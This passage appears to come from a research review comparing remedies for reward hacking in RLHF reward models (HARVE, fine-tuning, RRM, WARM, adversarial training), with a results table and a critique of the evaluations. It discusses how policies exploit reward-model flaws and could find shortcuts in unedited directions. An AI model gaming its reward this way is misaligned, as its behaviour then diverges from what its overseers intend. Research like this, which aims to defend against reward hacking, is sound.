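For each reward model, the team targeted the three or four types of professional flaw on which it did worst in the training data. They compared HARVE with fine-tuning on 157 RewardHackBench pairs mixed with five times as many ordinary ones. The fine-tuning baseline resembles the part of Crome that trains on answers made worse in one respect. These are averages over the eight reward models:

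| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flaws | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other flaws in RewardHackBench | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard version | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

The gain on targeted flaws is about 24 points, slightly more than the 21.1 given in the paper's text. HARVE is clearly better than fine-tuning on these flaws but worse on the others. According to the text, HARVE improved accuracy on non-targeted flaws for all eight models, but the detailed results show small declines for three of them.

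The comparison probably favours HARVE, because the fine-tuning runs were short and kept the reward head, the part that HARVE edits, frozen. Using five ordinary pairs instead of three for each RewardHackBench pair improved accuracy on the targeted flaws for seven of the eight models, although it added no examples of those flaws, which suggests that the baseline needed more training. The team also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so the gain on that benchmark is not fully independent.

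HARVE is quick to apply and needs few examples, with some directions coming from only three pairs. The hacking directions overlap with a direction for polished, elaborate writing, but removing that direction alone didn't help on average, so the edit must capture more than style. The edit can also overcorrect, since reversing the sign may lower the score of an answer whose confidence is justified.

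Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the edited reward models in RLHF or best-of-N sampling. An edit removes at most four directions from a space of at least 1,024, and a policy might find a shortcut in one of the remaining directions.

### Comparing results across papers

PURM, EPPO and HARVE each gave the best headline results in the paper that proposed it. A team has more reason to tune its own method than a competitor's, and usually knows better how to do it, though this doesn't make the results wrong. Hahm and colleagues had no remedy of their own to promote, but they argue that existing remedies are insufficient, and they chose a setting in which bias and quality are unusually hard to separate.

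How well RRM works can depend heavily on the setting. It was a strong baseline in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments but made almost no difference in those of Sun and colleagues. On biased data, it reduced the reward model's preference for the bias but did not remove it. These teams used different preference data, policies and judges. Versions of RRM can also differ in how they handle filtering and ties, which can affect the results.

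The findings on WARM are easier to reconcile. It did better than an ordinary reward model in Miao and colleagues' tests, where its six models may have made partly different mistakes, but worse on Hahm and colleagues' matched pairs, where all its models learned the same bias.

None of these comparisons includes all four remedies under one protocol. Hahm and colleagues come closest, testing weight averaging, RRM's added pairs and repeated retraining, but not adversarial training. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with RRM, and Beigi and colleagues compared it with an ensemble, but both used other data and other measures of exploitation. A direct comparison would give every method the same preference data, starting policy and tuning budget. It would also account for the extra labels needed for retraining and the extra computing time needed for an attacking policy, since either could instead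 be used to train a larger ordinary reward model.
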